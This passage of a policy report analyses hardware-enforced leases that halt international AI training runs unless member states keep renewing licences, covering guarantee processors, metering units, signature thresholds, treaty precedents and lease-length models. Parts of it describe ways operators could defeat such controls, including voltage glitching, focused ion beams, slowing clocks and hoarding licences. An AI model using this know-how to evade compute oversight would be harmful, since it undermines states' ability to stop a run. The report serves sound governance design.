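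The number of blocks is the main defence. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the nearby logic, then repeat this on thousands more chips. Ansari nonetheless sees a weakness in spreading the blocks across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

FlexHEG assigns all enforcement to the second processor inside its sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne call this the guarantee processor. It can block use of the accelerator when a secure clock or cycle counter shows that the accelerator has run for too long without a new licence. Each licence also specifies the oldest version of the rules the processor may run. An operator who has not installed the latest rules therefore cannot use the next licence, so the members can tighten the rules during a run without sending anyone to the site.

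The guarantee processor could be part of the accelerator or of the network card that connects it to other servers. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside developer to start, because data for other servers already passes through it and another company can make a replacement.

A rule change would need signatures from k of n members. The members have to choose k carefully, because a rule change can remove the lease itself. If renewal takes four of five members but a rule change takes only three, three members who want to continue can remove the renewal requirement.

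Ansari considers a single enclosed processor easier to protect than scattered blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much such a processor would slow the accelerator. Ansari's third option is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have. This would be cheapest, but engineers designed the counters to find software faults, and the chip's owner can access them through firmware. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules with cooperative cloud providers, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

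### Clock time, cycles or operations

The members also have to choose what the lease measures. The table shows a 24-hour lease on 100,000 H100s in three units, assuming each chip runs 1.75 billion cycles and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Unit | Size of the lease | If the operator runs the chips at half speed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Ends at 08:00 tomorrow | It still ends at 08:00 | Each enforcing component needs a clock that the operator cannot change |
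| Chip cycles | About 150 trillion per chip | It lasts 48 hours | Idle chips save up their allowance |
| Training operations | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ in total | It lasts 48 hours | The system has to count across the whole cluster |

Petrie's firmware design uses cycles because they closely approximate hours of use and every AI chip can count them. Chips also tend to have several internal clocks, so the firmware can compare their readings to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could count, including energy, memory traffic and data sent between chips. A meter that counted several of these at once would be harder to falsify.

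An operation count comes closest to measuring what the members presumably care about, which is how much further the model can develop before the run stops. But the total is hard to calculate when thousands of chips pass work to each other. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip added the sender's total to its own, the first chip would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

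Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate figure for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and send that list with its results. A processor that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip, instead of adding the two. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators already exchange.

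An operator might still stop at the limit, save the model and bring it back as "outside data" for a supposedly new run. To counter this, auditors could vouch for the data that enters the cluster, or the system could delay its entry. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

Only a lease measured in clock time limits the halting delay to a fixed number of hours. If the lease instead allows a set number of chip cycles, and two governments withdraw with 22 hours' worth left, the operator can halve the chips' speed and keep running for 44 hours, although the run makes no more progress than it would have in 22 hours at full speed. But the clock has to be trustworthy. An administrator can set back the clock on an ordinary server, and even a protected clock on the chip could run slow if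 someone changes its temperature or power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that corrects for such conditions and triggers a protective response, such as erasing the chip's keys, when its sensors detect something abnormal. The counter would also need a battery to keep time while the chip is off. Any remaining clock error adds to the halting delay, so it affects the choice of lease term.

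A lease can limit both time and cycles, for example by ending at 08:00 or after 150 trillion cycles, whichever comes first. The members then know the latest time the run will stop and the most computation it can do.

### Hoarded and lost allowances

An operator who expects the members to withdraw has a reason to build up a reserve by saving licences or leaving chips idle while their allowance lasts. To discourage operators from saving licences, Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring chips to prove they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest a trusted clock so that each licence can have an expiry date. Petrie and Aarne propose usage reports to address idle chips.

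On their own, both of Petrie's designs let permission build up. In the firmware version, unused licences can wait in memory until the meter reaches zero, while the security block adds each new allowance to whatever remains. Permission would also build up if each heartbeat added time to the lease instead of resetting its expiry time. A shared lease therefore needs a ceiling, so that a new licence fills the meter to 24 hours' worth at most.

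Even with a ceiling, an allowance that counts cycles starts when the operator loads the licence, not when the members sign it. On day 40 of the five-state run, the members sign renewals at midnight and at 08:00, and two governments withdraw at 10:00. If the operator loads the midnight licence at once but holds the 08:00 licence until the meter has almost run out, the chips run until the following midnight and then for another 24 hours. The halting delay is then 38 hours instead of 22. A security block could prevent this by discarding each nonce after a few minutes, but the members' signatures would then have to arrive within that time.

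In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. This prevents an attacker from restoring an old meter reading, but some machines in a large cluster restart every day, and a chip that restarts at 09:00 should not have to wait until the 16:00 heartbeat for a new allowance. The members' signing service could issue one at any hour, provided that the new allowance covers only the time left on the current lease.

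O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that would keep its value when the power fails. A capacitor would supply enough energy to copy the reading into permanent memory. The designers would have to make sure that an attacker could not corrupt the saved reading by cutting the power at the right moment.

### Tying the lease to one declared run

A basic chip licence permits any work. An operator could therefore use licences for the approved run to train a different model, and members could not stop the approved run without also halting everything else on the same chips.

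The members can start by putting a digest of the job's specification in each renewal. The digest is a short code calculated from the program, data, initial weights and list of accelerators, and it changes if any of them changes. To confirm that the machines are running the job the digest describes, a key service could require proof of the loaded software from a trusted execution environment before releasing a key. In April 2026, however, Ansari judged these environments better suited to checking a single accelerator than a whole frontier run, because versions that cover a cluster were not ready for production.

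Signed code also helps enforce a lease. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* extends its signature checks from firmware to the small compiled programs that carry out each step of a job, but it warns that an attacker could arrange harmless steps into a sequence that leaks data. Checking every step does not establish that the lease covers the whole run, because the same matrix multiplications can train almost any model.

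Petrie and Aarne propose a more thorough check, in which the developer declares every operation and the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample. They estimate that each accelerator would generate about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators, so the processors would have to split the work of checking or summarising them. Creating the declaration language and the checking system would take roughly 20 person-years. The security blocks could in principle also accept licences for particular weights or workloads, but Petrie leaves that to future work.

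It would be easier to make renewal depend on evidence about the previous period. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving a chip its next licence only after auditors have seen proof of how the operator used it. Members could gather some of this evidence without relying on the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the pattern of electric current a chip draws during permitted work, then flags any departure from it. The researchers clamped a probe to a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Their method needs no examples of forbidden work, unlike classifiers that learn to recognise training. One such classifier, by Gargiulo and Kulp, was 97% accurate on model families that were not in its training data.

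A current monitor cannot stop a run but can give the members a reason not to renew the lease. It may miss a substitution if the operator trains on different data with the same code, because the chip would do much the same arithmetic.

### Tampering and chips outside the lease

An operator with physical access can attack the enforcement mechanism. Briefly disturbing the voltage just as a chip checks a signature can make the chip accept a false one. A focused ion beam can rewire individual circuits. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious case. In a joint project, the host state could be such an attacker. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate.

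Some enclosures only show that someone has opened them. That may be enough to verify past use, since an inspector can find the damage later, but it does not stop an operator who no longer cares about getting caught. To enforce a lease, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator, for example by sending a destructive voltage through the chip, before an attacker can bypass the guarantee processor. The members can tolerate a few successful attacks because a frontier run needs tens of thousands of working accelerators.

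Chips without the mechanism are a bigger gap, because a copy of the weights will run on them even after the lease expires. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands and possibly millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site of that size would take a long time to complete a frontier training run, but it could serve a trained model to many users.

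### How soon the hardware could be ready

Chip companies already sell products with features that depend on a licence. Intel On Demand, for example, lets customers pay to unlock extra functions on Intel server processors. But CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warns that designers of commercial mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state that could finish training a frontier model by defeating a lease has much more to gain than a customer who gets some Intel features for free.

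The published estimates of development time start from different dates and assume different amounts of help from manufacturers.

| Mechanism | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, 12 to reach customers at best | Petrie, 2024 |
| Licensing in more secure hardware | 2 to 4 years to reach new chips | Petrie, 2024 |
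| FlexHEG through a firmware update or added parts | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |
| FlexHEG built into accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier work | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |

The longest estimate allows one to four years to change the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use, counted from when manufacturers begin active work. The twelve months in Petrie's firmware estimate passed in 2025. As of early December 2026, no AI accelerator in production appears to halt when a group of states stops renewing its licence.

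Most progress in 2026 has been in verifying where chips are. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia is requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, and will send inspectors to check for diverted chips. Congress is considering a similar requirement in the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. In November, negotiators were working to include it in the annual defence bill.

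*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Periodic visits by auditors could count as that mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so it could apply the law without requiring a meter, a licence check or any means of halting the chip. If it requires electronic location checks, the chips will at least need a secure way to identify themselves to an outside server, which a licensing system could also use.

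## Deciding who must renew and who can stop the run

Once a component can enforce expiry, the members have to decide whose signatures will keep it from halting the run. If renewal requires signatures from k of the n members, any n − k + 1 members can stop the run by refusing to sign. For any m members to be able to stop the run, the renewal threshold therefore has to be n − m + 1. The table compares a lease in a nine-member project with a rule that requires the same majority to order a stop.

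| Majority required | Members who can stop the run by not renewing | Members who must agree on a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 9 |

When five of the nine members must agree, renewing a lease and ordering a stop take the same number of votes, but the outcomes can still differ if a member takes no position. Suppose four governments want to continue, four want to stop, and the ninth has no cabinet in place and does nothing. Neither side has five votes, so a run that needs renewal ends when its lease expires, while a run that needs a stop order continues. Under a unanimity rule, a single government can end a lease by refusing to renew it, but it can also block a stop order.

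A very low signature threshold protects the operator instead of the objectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, describes a licence that any one of several major states could sign, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. This prevents one government from disabling another's chips out of spite, but a state that wants to halt a run cannot do so alone.

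A threshold of half or less also lets two rival groups renew different versions of the same run. If more than half must sign, any two groups of signers overlap, so at least one government would have to sign both conflicting renewals. With n members and a threshold of k, the overlap is at least 2k − n, so for nine members it is at least one at a threshold of five and three at a threshold of six. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar danger with chip rules, where states agree on a stricter version but a few secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. One remedy they suggest is keeping each government's signing key in a tamper-proof processor that numbers its signatures and cannot produce two that conflict.

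### Counting votes in the Forethought proposal

When members have unequal votes, whether a group of them can block a decision depends on their combined voting weight. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, gives enough detail for a worked example. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

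The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

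Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The proposal doesn't include a lease, and its list of major decisions covers deploying a model but not starting or continuing a training run. If a training lease were added, renewing it would presumably be an ordinary decision, which the US could make alone.

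| Rule for renewal | Who can renew | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | The US alone | The US alone |
| Two-thirds of votes | The US, with holders of another 14.7% | The US alone, or any others who together hold more than a third |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The US, with holders of another 14.7%, if at least six founders agree | The US alone, any others who together hold more than a third, or any four founders |

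The smaller founders depend heavily on the second condition for major decisions. All eight together hold only 15% of the votes, too few to block a two-thirds majority. Under that condition, any four of them could block a decision, even if they held only 7.5% of the votes. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If governments adopted the draft as it stands, the smaller founders would lose their main means of stopping a deployment.

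The American share could also grow without a rule change. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting equity counted, the US would hold 52 of 77 shares, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself. A treaty with weighted votes needs to specify the total from which the threshold is calculated.

Outside this voting system, Forethought gives the founders a much stronger power: the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Half of the data centres would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries, and the switches are meant to protect the other founders if, for example, the US took full control of the data centres after AGI was developed. If each leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop the whole project, as it could under a nine-of-nine lease. But a kill switch is a stop order, so the US might be able to block New Zealand's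 signal to the data centres on American territory.

A second version of the note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds in a footnote that the US might not accept the kill switches. Under its alternative, each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy that share if it thinks others have broken the agreement. A founder with 2% of the chips could slow the project slightly but not stop it. A lease could divide power in the same way without destroying any hardware, if each founder renewed the licences for its own chips.

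### Why the cost of a halt affects the bargain

Two members with equal votes can have very different bargaining power if one of them minds a halt much less than the other. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a similar situation in local politics. An official who wants the largest possible budget puts one proposal to the voters. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The official therefore asks for the most that a majority would still prefer to the fallback.

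Suppose the deciding voter's ideal school budget is $10 million, and a dollar too much is as bad for this voter as a dollar too little. The voter will accept up to $12 million if rejection would leave the schools with $8 million, and up to $20 million if rejection would leave them with nothing. The worse fallback lets the official who proposes the budget get approval for $8 million more, even though the voter's ideal budget hasn't changed.

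Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget proposal often had little or no money to fall back on. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

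If an AI lease is not renewed, the run halts, so the party that can best tolerate a halt has the advantage in negotiating the renewal. If the host state drafts each renewal, it can add terms that the others would normally reject, such as a larger cluster or fewer inspections, because they would lose the run by refusing. If a reluctant member can set its own conditions for signing, the members that most need the run will accept them.

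The members could reduce this advantage by making a halt less damaging. They cannot copy Oregon's solution, since a run that continues on its old terms after a failed renewal has no lease. But they can make sure that a halted run leaves a usable checkpoint and that every member keeps its rights to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar "baseline ruleset" for chips, which would still allow small jobs, and perhaps models already found safe, after the main rules expire, though they expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

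Romer and Rosenthal's model covers a single vote in which the official knows what every voter wants. But lease renewals recur, so a member that extracts a concession soon has to deal with the others again.

### Mandates that lapse unless states renew them

From 2014, the UN Security Council allowed aid convoys to enter areas of Syria outside the government's control without the government's consent, under a mandate that lapsed unless the Council renewed it. Renewal required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so any seven members could block it together, and Russia, as a permanent member, could block it alone.

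Security Council Report's *The Demise of the Syria Cross-border Aid Mechanism* (2023) describes how renewals of the aid mandate became negotiations. By 2020 only one of the four original crossings remained in the mandate, and Russian vetoes had become a step toward compromise. In July 2023 the sponsors first proposed a twelve-month renewal, and Russia proposed six months. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*, a nine-month compromise won 13 votes but Russia vetoed it, and Russia's own draft got two votes. This time Russia did not return to the negotiations, and the mandate ended.

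Within days, Syria offered to let the UN use the same crossing for six months, on condition that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise distribution. OCHA, the UN's aid coordination office, objected to this condition. UN deliveries through the crossing resumed on 19 September, 71 days after the mandate lapsed. *UN winds down Türkiye-Syria aid route, after more than 65,000 lifesaving journeys* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN closed the operation in May 2026 because ordinary commercial routes had reopened.

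The state that controlled the territory had offered a replacement mandate on its own terms. The host of a joint AI project could do the same after a lease expires, so the component that enforces the lease must not accept a licence from the host alone. Russia also argued that the UN's duty to report on Syrian aid had ended with the mandate, while other Council members thought it continued. An AI lease should therefore list the duties that continue after it expires, such as inspection and the safekeeping of checkpoints.

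The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all 27 governments renew them. In 2025, Hungary won concessions before agreeing to two sanctions renewals. In January it threatened to refuse, and agreed only after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March, the governments renewed a separate list of sanctioned people, but dropped four names after Hungary had pressed for removals.

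In December 2025 the other governments got around the veto for the most valuable measure by using an emergency economic power, which requires only a qualified majority, to freeze about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets indefinitely. The wider economic sanctions still had to be renewed every six months. Members of an AI project who tire of repeated demands might similarly try to replace the lease with a permanent authorization, which is a good reason to make the lease harder to abolish than to renew.

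The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how states can get around a veto by choosing what happens by default. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) explains that any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the Security Council. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, the old sanctions would return automatically, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to preserve the relief.

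France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025 that Iran had breached the deal. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief and nine voted against. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records the Secretariat's position that the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia, China and Iran dispute this. According to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026), they argue that the European notice was legally flawed, so the resolution behind the deal expired normally in October 2025 and ended the sanctions for good.

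The dispute has made the sanctions difficult to supervise. In September 2026, the committee that oversees them had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that a week later Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which had 11 votes in favour. Because only the panel needed renewal, the veto removed the monitors and left the sanctions in place.

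A chip that counts signatures would leave less room to argue about whether a lease had expired, although governments could still dispute who was entitled to sign. The loss of the panel suggests that if a project's inspectors need a separate mandate, a member could block it and let the run continue unobserved. This problem is easier to avoid, because the members can make each renewal of the run invalid unless the inspectors' mandate is also in force.

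### Hold-up and how to limit it

Critics of a lease can point to Hungary's demands as an example of hold-up, in which one party extracts a concession by withholding something the others need. The concession may have nothing to do with what is withheld. Under Texas law, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep them. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, wanted a special session on unrelated bills, and he got it by holding back a bill that would have kept several agencies open, including the board that licenses doctors.

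A small member of an AI project may lose little money by refusing to renew. At the $200,000 an hour estimated earlier for an idle cluster, a halt costs $4.8 million a day. A member that pays 2% of the bill would lose about $96,000 a day, while the others would lose $4.7 million. If every member must sign, that member can make a very credible threat to refuse.

Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous form of hold-up, in which a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could block renewals for everyone else. It would then be the only member still able to train large models, so it would want the halt to last. The power to block renewals should therefore be limited, even if the members all trust one another now.

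Their basic design requires every approving state to sign new rules but lets a majority extend existing ones, which might otherwise expire after three months. A joint training run with nine members could similarly need all nine signatures to start but only six to renew. Four members would then have to refuse renewal to stop the run, whereas one could stop it if renewal had to be unanimous. The drawback is that a government with alarming evidence would have to convince three others, some of which may have invested heavily in the run.

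A lower threshold helps less in small groups. If three blocs share control and any two can renew, two can still stop the run to put pressure on the third. States will also want to know exactly how many refusals it takes to block a renewal. Aarne and Petrie give this number as n − k, which is three when there are nine votes (n) and a threshold of six (k). But three refusals leave six signatures, enough to renew, so blocking takes four.

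Requiring unanimity also lets the state most willing to take risks block a new restriction, but it lets the most cautious state stop a run by refusing to renew it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome such a veto over AI research, since the research could affect everyone. They think the veto would be most feasible if chips used for deployment had separate rules. A project could apply that distinction by requiring nine signatures to renew a training run but only five to renew a deployed model that hospitals rely on.

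The members can also limit what anyone may attach to a renewal. If each renewal contains a digest of the approved job, a host that wants a larger cluster or different data must seek a new start-up approval, which has a higher threshold. Romer and Rosenthal found that whoever drafts the proposal has an advantage, and this limit removes much of it.

Limiting the reasons for refusal is harder, because the enforcing component only counts signatures and cannot detect motives. A treaty could require a government to publish its reasons, or charge it for the idle machines if arbitrators find that the refusal was unrelated to the project. The charge might also deter a government with real but incomplete evidence of danger from refusing. Requiring published reasons is safer, but some governments will not be embarrassed by publishing weak ones.

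Scheduled reviews can reduce opportunities for hold-up. The 90-day run in the five-state example has 270 renewals. If governments make a deliberate decision only on days 30 and 60, and their software signs the other renewals, most bargaining should happen on those two dates. The developers can also have test results ready for each review.

Fixed dates can also lead to last-minute negotiations. In the Syria talks, the sponsors of the nine-month compromise were still revising it hours before the mandate expired. The members of an AI project should hold each review several days before its result takes effect, so that officials are not still negotiating as the current lease runs out.

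### When renewal becomes a formality

A lease can also be useless if it is too easy to renew. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Presidents have an incentive to renew because they would lose powers if an emergency lapsed. An AI operator that controlled enough of the signatures needed for renewal would have the same incentive.

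Legislatures sometimes remove the expiry date altogether. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress expanded surveillance powers and attached an expiry date to 16 sections. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two until they lapsed in 2020. The renewals may have been justified, since a power can remain useful, but these cases suggest that an expiry date alone does little to make anyone reconsider.

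In the 1970s, Congress considered bills that would have required it to review federal programmes every five years, with their funding starting from zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that overloaded committees might become lax, and that agencies running popular programmes could then use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger one. Members of an AI project who receive three renewal requests a day could become just as inattentive, and a host state could exploit this as the agencies could have.

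Texas gets more from its expiry dates because a permanent commission with its own staff must examine each agency before its closing date and recommend whether to keep it. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies since the system began in 1977. An AI project could likewise have independent evaluators report before each scheduled review, and require officials to sign a statement that they have read the report. A signature would identify who is responsible, though it cannot show that they thought about the report.

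### Telling silence from refusal

Under a lease, a missing signature counts as a refusal, whatever its cause. Diplomats often use the opposite convention, a "silence procedure", in which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. The sponsors of the 2023 Syria resolution used one for an earlier draft, and Russia objected the next day. The members of an AI project can choose whether silence counts as consent or refusal in each part of the renewal process.

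| Method | What a government does to continue | What silence means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic heartbeat | Leaves its signing software switched on | Refusal, though an outage looks the same | The software may keep signing after officials stop paying attention |
| Deliberate vote | Has an official approve each renewal | Refusal | An absent minister can help end the run |
| Signed notice of withdrawal | Nothing | Consent | The operator may block or ignore the notice |

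A notice of withdrawal has the same weakness as a stop order, so it works better alongside automatic heartbeats than in place of them. If each government keeps its signing software on its own territory, an official can withdraw consent by switching the software off. The government then sends the notice so that the other members know the missing signature is deliberate.

Members can use this information to work out early whether the lease can be renewed. Suppose a nine-member project needs six signatures, and a heartbeat brings five signatures and three signed refusals, while one government doesn't respond. That government's signature would be enough, so the project's staff should try to reach it by another route. If a fourth government refuses, at most five members can sign, and the operator should begin an orderly halt without waiting for the term to end. The enforcing component could also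 stop the run as soon as it received four signed refusals, with expiry as the backup if someone intercepted them.

The members might allow a grace period for silence but not for refusal. A hostile operator would then have a reason to intercept refusals and make them look like a communications failure, so the grace period has to count towards the longest halting delay. The length of the term will partly determine how often honest governments fall silent. A government that has lost its key share will also appear silent until the members replace the share.

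Governments can combine the three methods by putting their own signing software on a lease. At each scheduled review, an official would authorize the software to sign heartbeats until a few days after the next review. If nobody renewed that authorization, the software would stop signing. The government would not have to approve 270 renewals by hand, and its consent could not continue for months just because nobody had switched the software off.

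## Setting the length of the lease

A long lease lets a run survive a long communications failure, but it also lets the operator keep going longer after the members withdraw their consent. Gray and Cheriton faced a similar choice with their file caches. A longer lease meant fewer checks with the server, but a longer wait for other users if a workstation crashed.

A lease is also shorter for the workstation that receives it than for the server that grants it, because the grant takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the effective term is

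t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_c | Effective term, for which the workstation can use the file without checking |
| t_s | Term that the server grants |
| m_prop | Time a message takes to cross the network |
| m_proc | Time a computer takes to send or receive a message, counted once at each end |
| ε | Allowance for the difference between the clocks |

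If the delays use up the whole term, t_c is zero. Such a lease is worse than none, because the workstation can never use it and other users still have to wait for it to expire.

Gray and Cheriton chose a term of about ten seconds after recording a workstation's file requests while it recompiled a program. The workstation made 0.864 read requests a second. Each read would need a check with the server if there were no lease, but one check covers 1 + 0.864t_c reads under a lease of t_c seconds. A ten-second term therefore removes about 90% of the checks, which had made up 30% of the server's traffic, so total traffic would fall by 27%. Leases that never expired would save only a few per cent more, and if a workstation crashed while holding one, others could wait forever to change the file. The recording covered a single workstation, so the results for shared files are estimates from a model.

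Lengthening an AI lease should bring the same diminishing returns, because most communications failures are short. The effective term matters too, although the main delay here is the time governments take to sign. If a 24-hour term runs from the moment the cluster requests renewal, and the signatures take three hours to collect, the run gets 21 hours. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) uses this rule for jobs on supercomputers. Each machine counts its lease from the time of its request, minus a safety margin, so a slow reply cannot extend its permission.

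Gray and Cheriton noted that a workstation with a slow clock might keep using an expired lease, but considered this much rarer than a crash or a lost message. They did not have to plan for a dishonest operator. Honest clock errors are easy to allow for. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, shows that if every clock runs within a fraction ρ of the true rate, the party granting a lease should wait (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the lease's length before treating it as over. For a 72-hour lease and clocks accurate to 0.01%, that adds 52 seconds. But Trencséni assumes that nobody cheats, as do Hupfeld, Kolbeck and colleagues (2008) in *FaTLease*, a system in which a majority of computers agree on each lease. An operator who makes the clock run at half speed can use a 72-hour lease for 144 hours.

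*T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a lease for a computer whose operating system an attacker controls. The attacker has to interrupt the protected program to tamper with its timer, so the program looks for interruptions and checks the timer after each one. It also times a set of instructions that the attacker cannot speed up or slow down, to check whether the timer is running at the right rate. The design depends on two features of Intel processors, so AI accelerators would need their own version.

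### How long a run can continue after consent ends

The halting delay has four parts:

halting delay = remaining term + grace period + unused licences + enforcement time

The remaining term lies between T − R and T, so a 72-hour term with 12-hour renewals leaves 60 to 72 hours.

A grace period adds its full length to the halting delay, even if the run has to slow down during it. In NVIDIA's software for sharing a graphics chip among several users, an unlicensed user's programs slow down after 20 minutes, and the chip stops accepting general calculations after 24 hours. An AI lease with the same schedule would have a halting delay 24 hours longer than its term, although the run would make less progress in that time.

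Each unused licence also adds its full length if the operator can save it for later, as in Petrie's firmware design.

Software can enforce a lease very quickly. *Nexus* (2026), a system for connecting AI agents across devices, uses leases to decide which network routes are still valid. In tests, each route had a five-second lease. Routes that renewed every two seconds stayed available throughout, and those that stopped renewing disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration. A large cluster would take longer to stop, especially if it saved a checkpoint first.

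These additions can double the delay. Suppose the 72-hour lease has a 12-hour grace period, the operator has kept one unused 72-hour licence, and the cluster needs 15 minutes to shut down. The run could then continue for about 156 hours, or six and a half days. Members who want a limit of 72 hours should therefore apply it to the total. If the grace period and shutdown time stay the same and operators can't save licences, the lease term could be just under 60 hours.

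### How often a lease would expire by accident

A simple model shows how the term affects accidental expiry. Suppose outages prevent the members from renewing L times a year and last m hours on average. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are much more common than long ones, the chance that an outage lasts longer than x hours is exp(−x/m).

The cautious assumption is that every outage starts just before a renewal is due. The lease then has only T − R hours left, and it expires if the outage lasts longer than that. Assuming that the members renew as soon as an outage ends,

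accidental expiries a year = L × exp(−(T − R)/m)

The table uses four outages a year, averaging eight hours each. In its last column, one outage in 50 is more serious, such as one caused by a cyberattack on several governments, and these last ten days on average. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| Term | Renewal interval | Remaining term at withdrawal | Accidental expiries a year | With rare long outages |
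|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18–24 hours | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23–24 hours | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 48 hours | 12 hours | 36–48 hours | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 72 hours | 12 hours | 60–72 hours | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| 7 days | 12 hours | 156–168 hours | Almost none | 0.04 |

In the simple model, moving from a 24-hour term with six-hour renewals to a 72-hour term with 12-hour renewals cuts accidents from one every two or three years to one every 450 years. If outages started at random times instead of just before a renewal, the accident rate would be about 30% lower for the 24-hour lease and about 50% lower for the 72-hour lease.

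Renewing more often also helps. With a 24-hour term, hourly renewals nearly halve the number of accidents compared with six-hourly ones, without changing the longest halting delay. However, when members withdraw late in the interval, hourly renewals reduce the delay by less on average. They also require more signatures, but this hardly matters if software produces them.

The result for the 72-hour lease depends heavily on how common long outages are. Including rare ten-day outages raises that lease's accident rate almost thirtyfold, from 0.002 to 0.06 a year, but barely changes the rate for the 24-hour lease. Beyond three days, a longer term mostly protects against events too rare for their frequency to be estimated well, so nobody should be persuaded by a claim that a lease will lapse only once in several centuries.

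### Balancing accidents against overruns

The members can choose a term by comparing the cost of accidental halts with the harm from runs that continue after consent ends. Let C be the cost of one accidental halt, w the number of genuine withdrawals a year, and H the harm done by each hour of overrun. If every overrun lasts for the full term, which is again cautious, the expected yearly cost is

L × C × exp(−(T − R)/m) + w × H × T

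Making the term one hour longer adds w × H to the second part and reduces the first. The total is lowest when the two changes cancel out, which gives the best term, T*:

T* = R + m × ln(L × C/(m × w × H))

If L × C is smaller than m × w × H, the logarithm is negative, and the term should be as short as the renewal interval allows.

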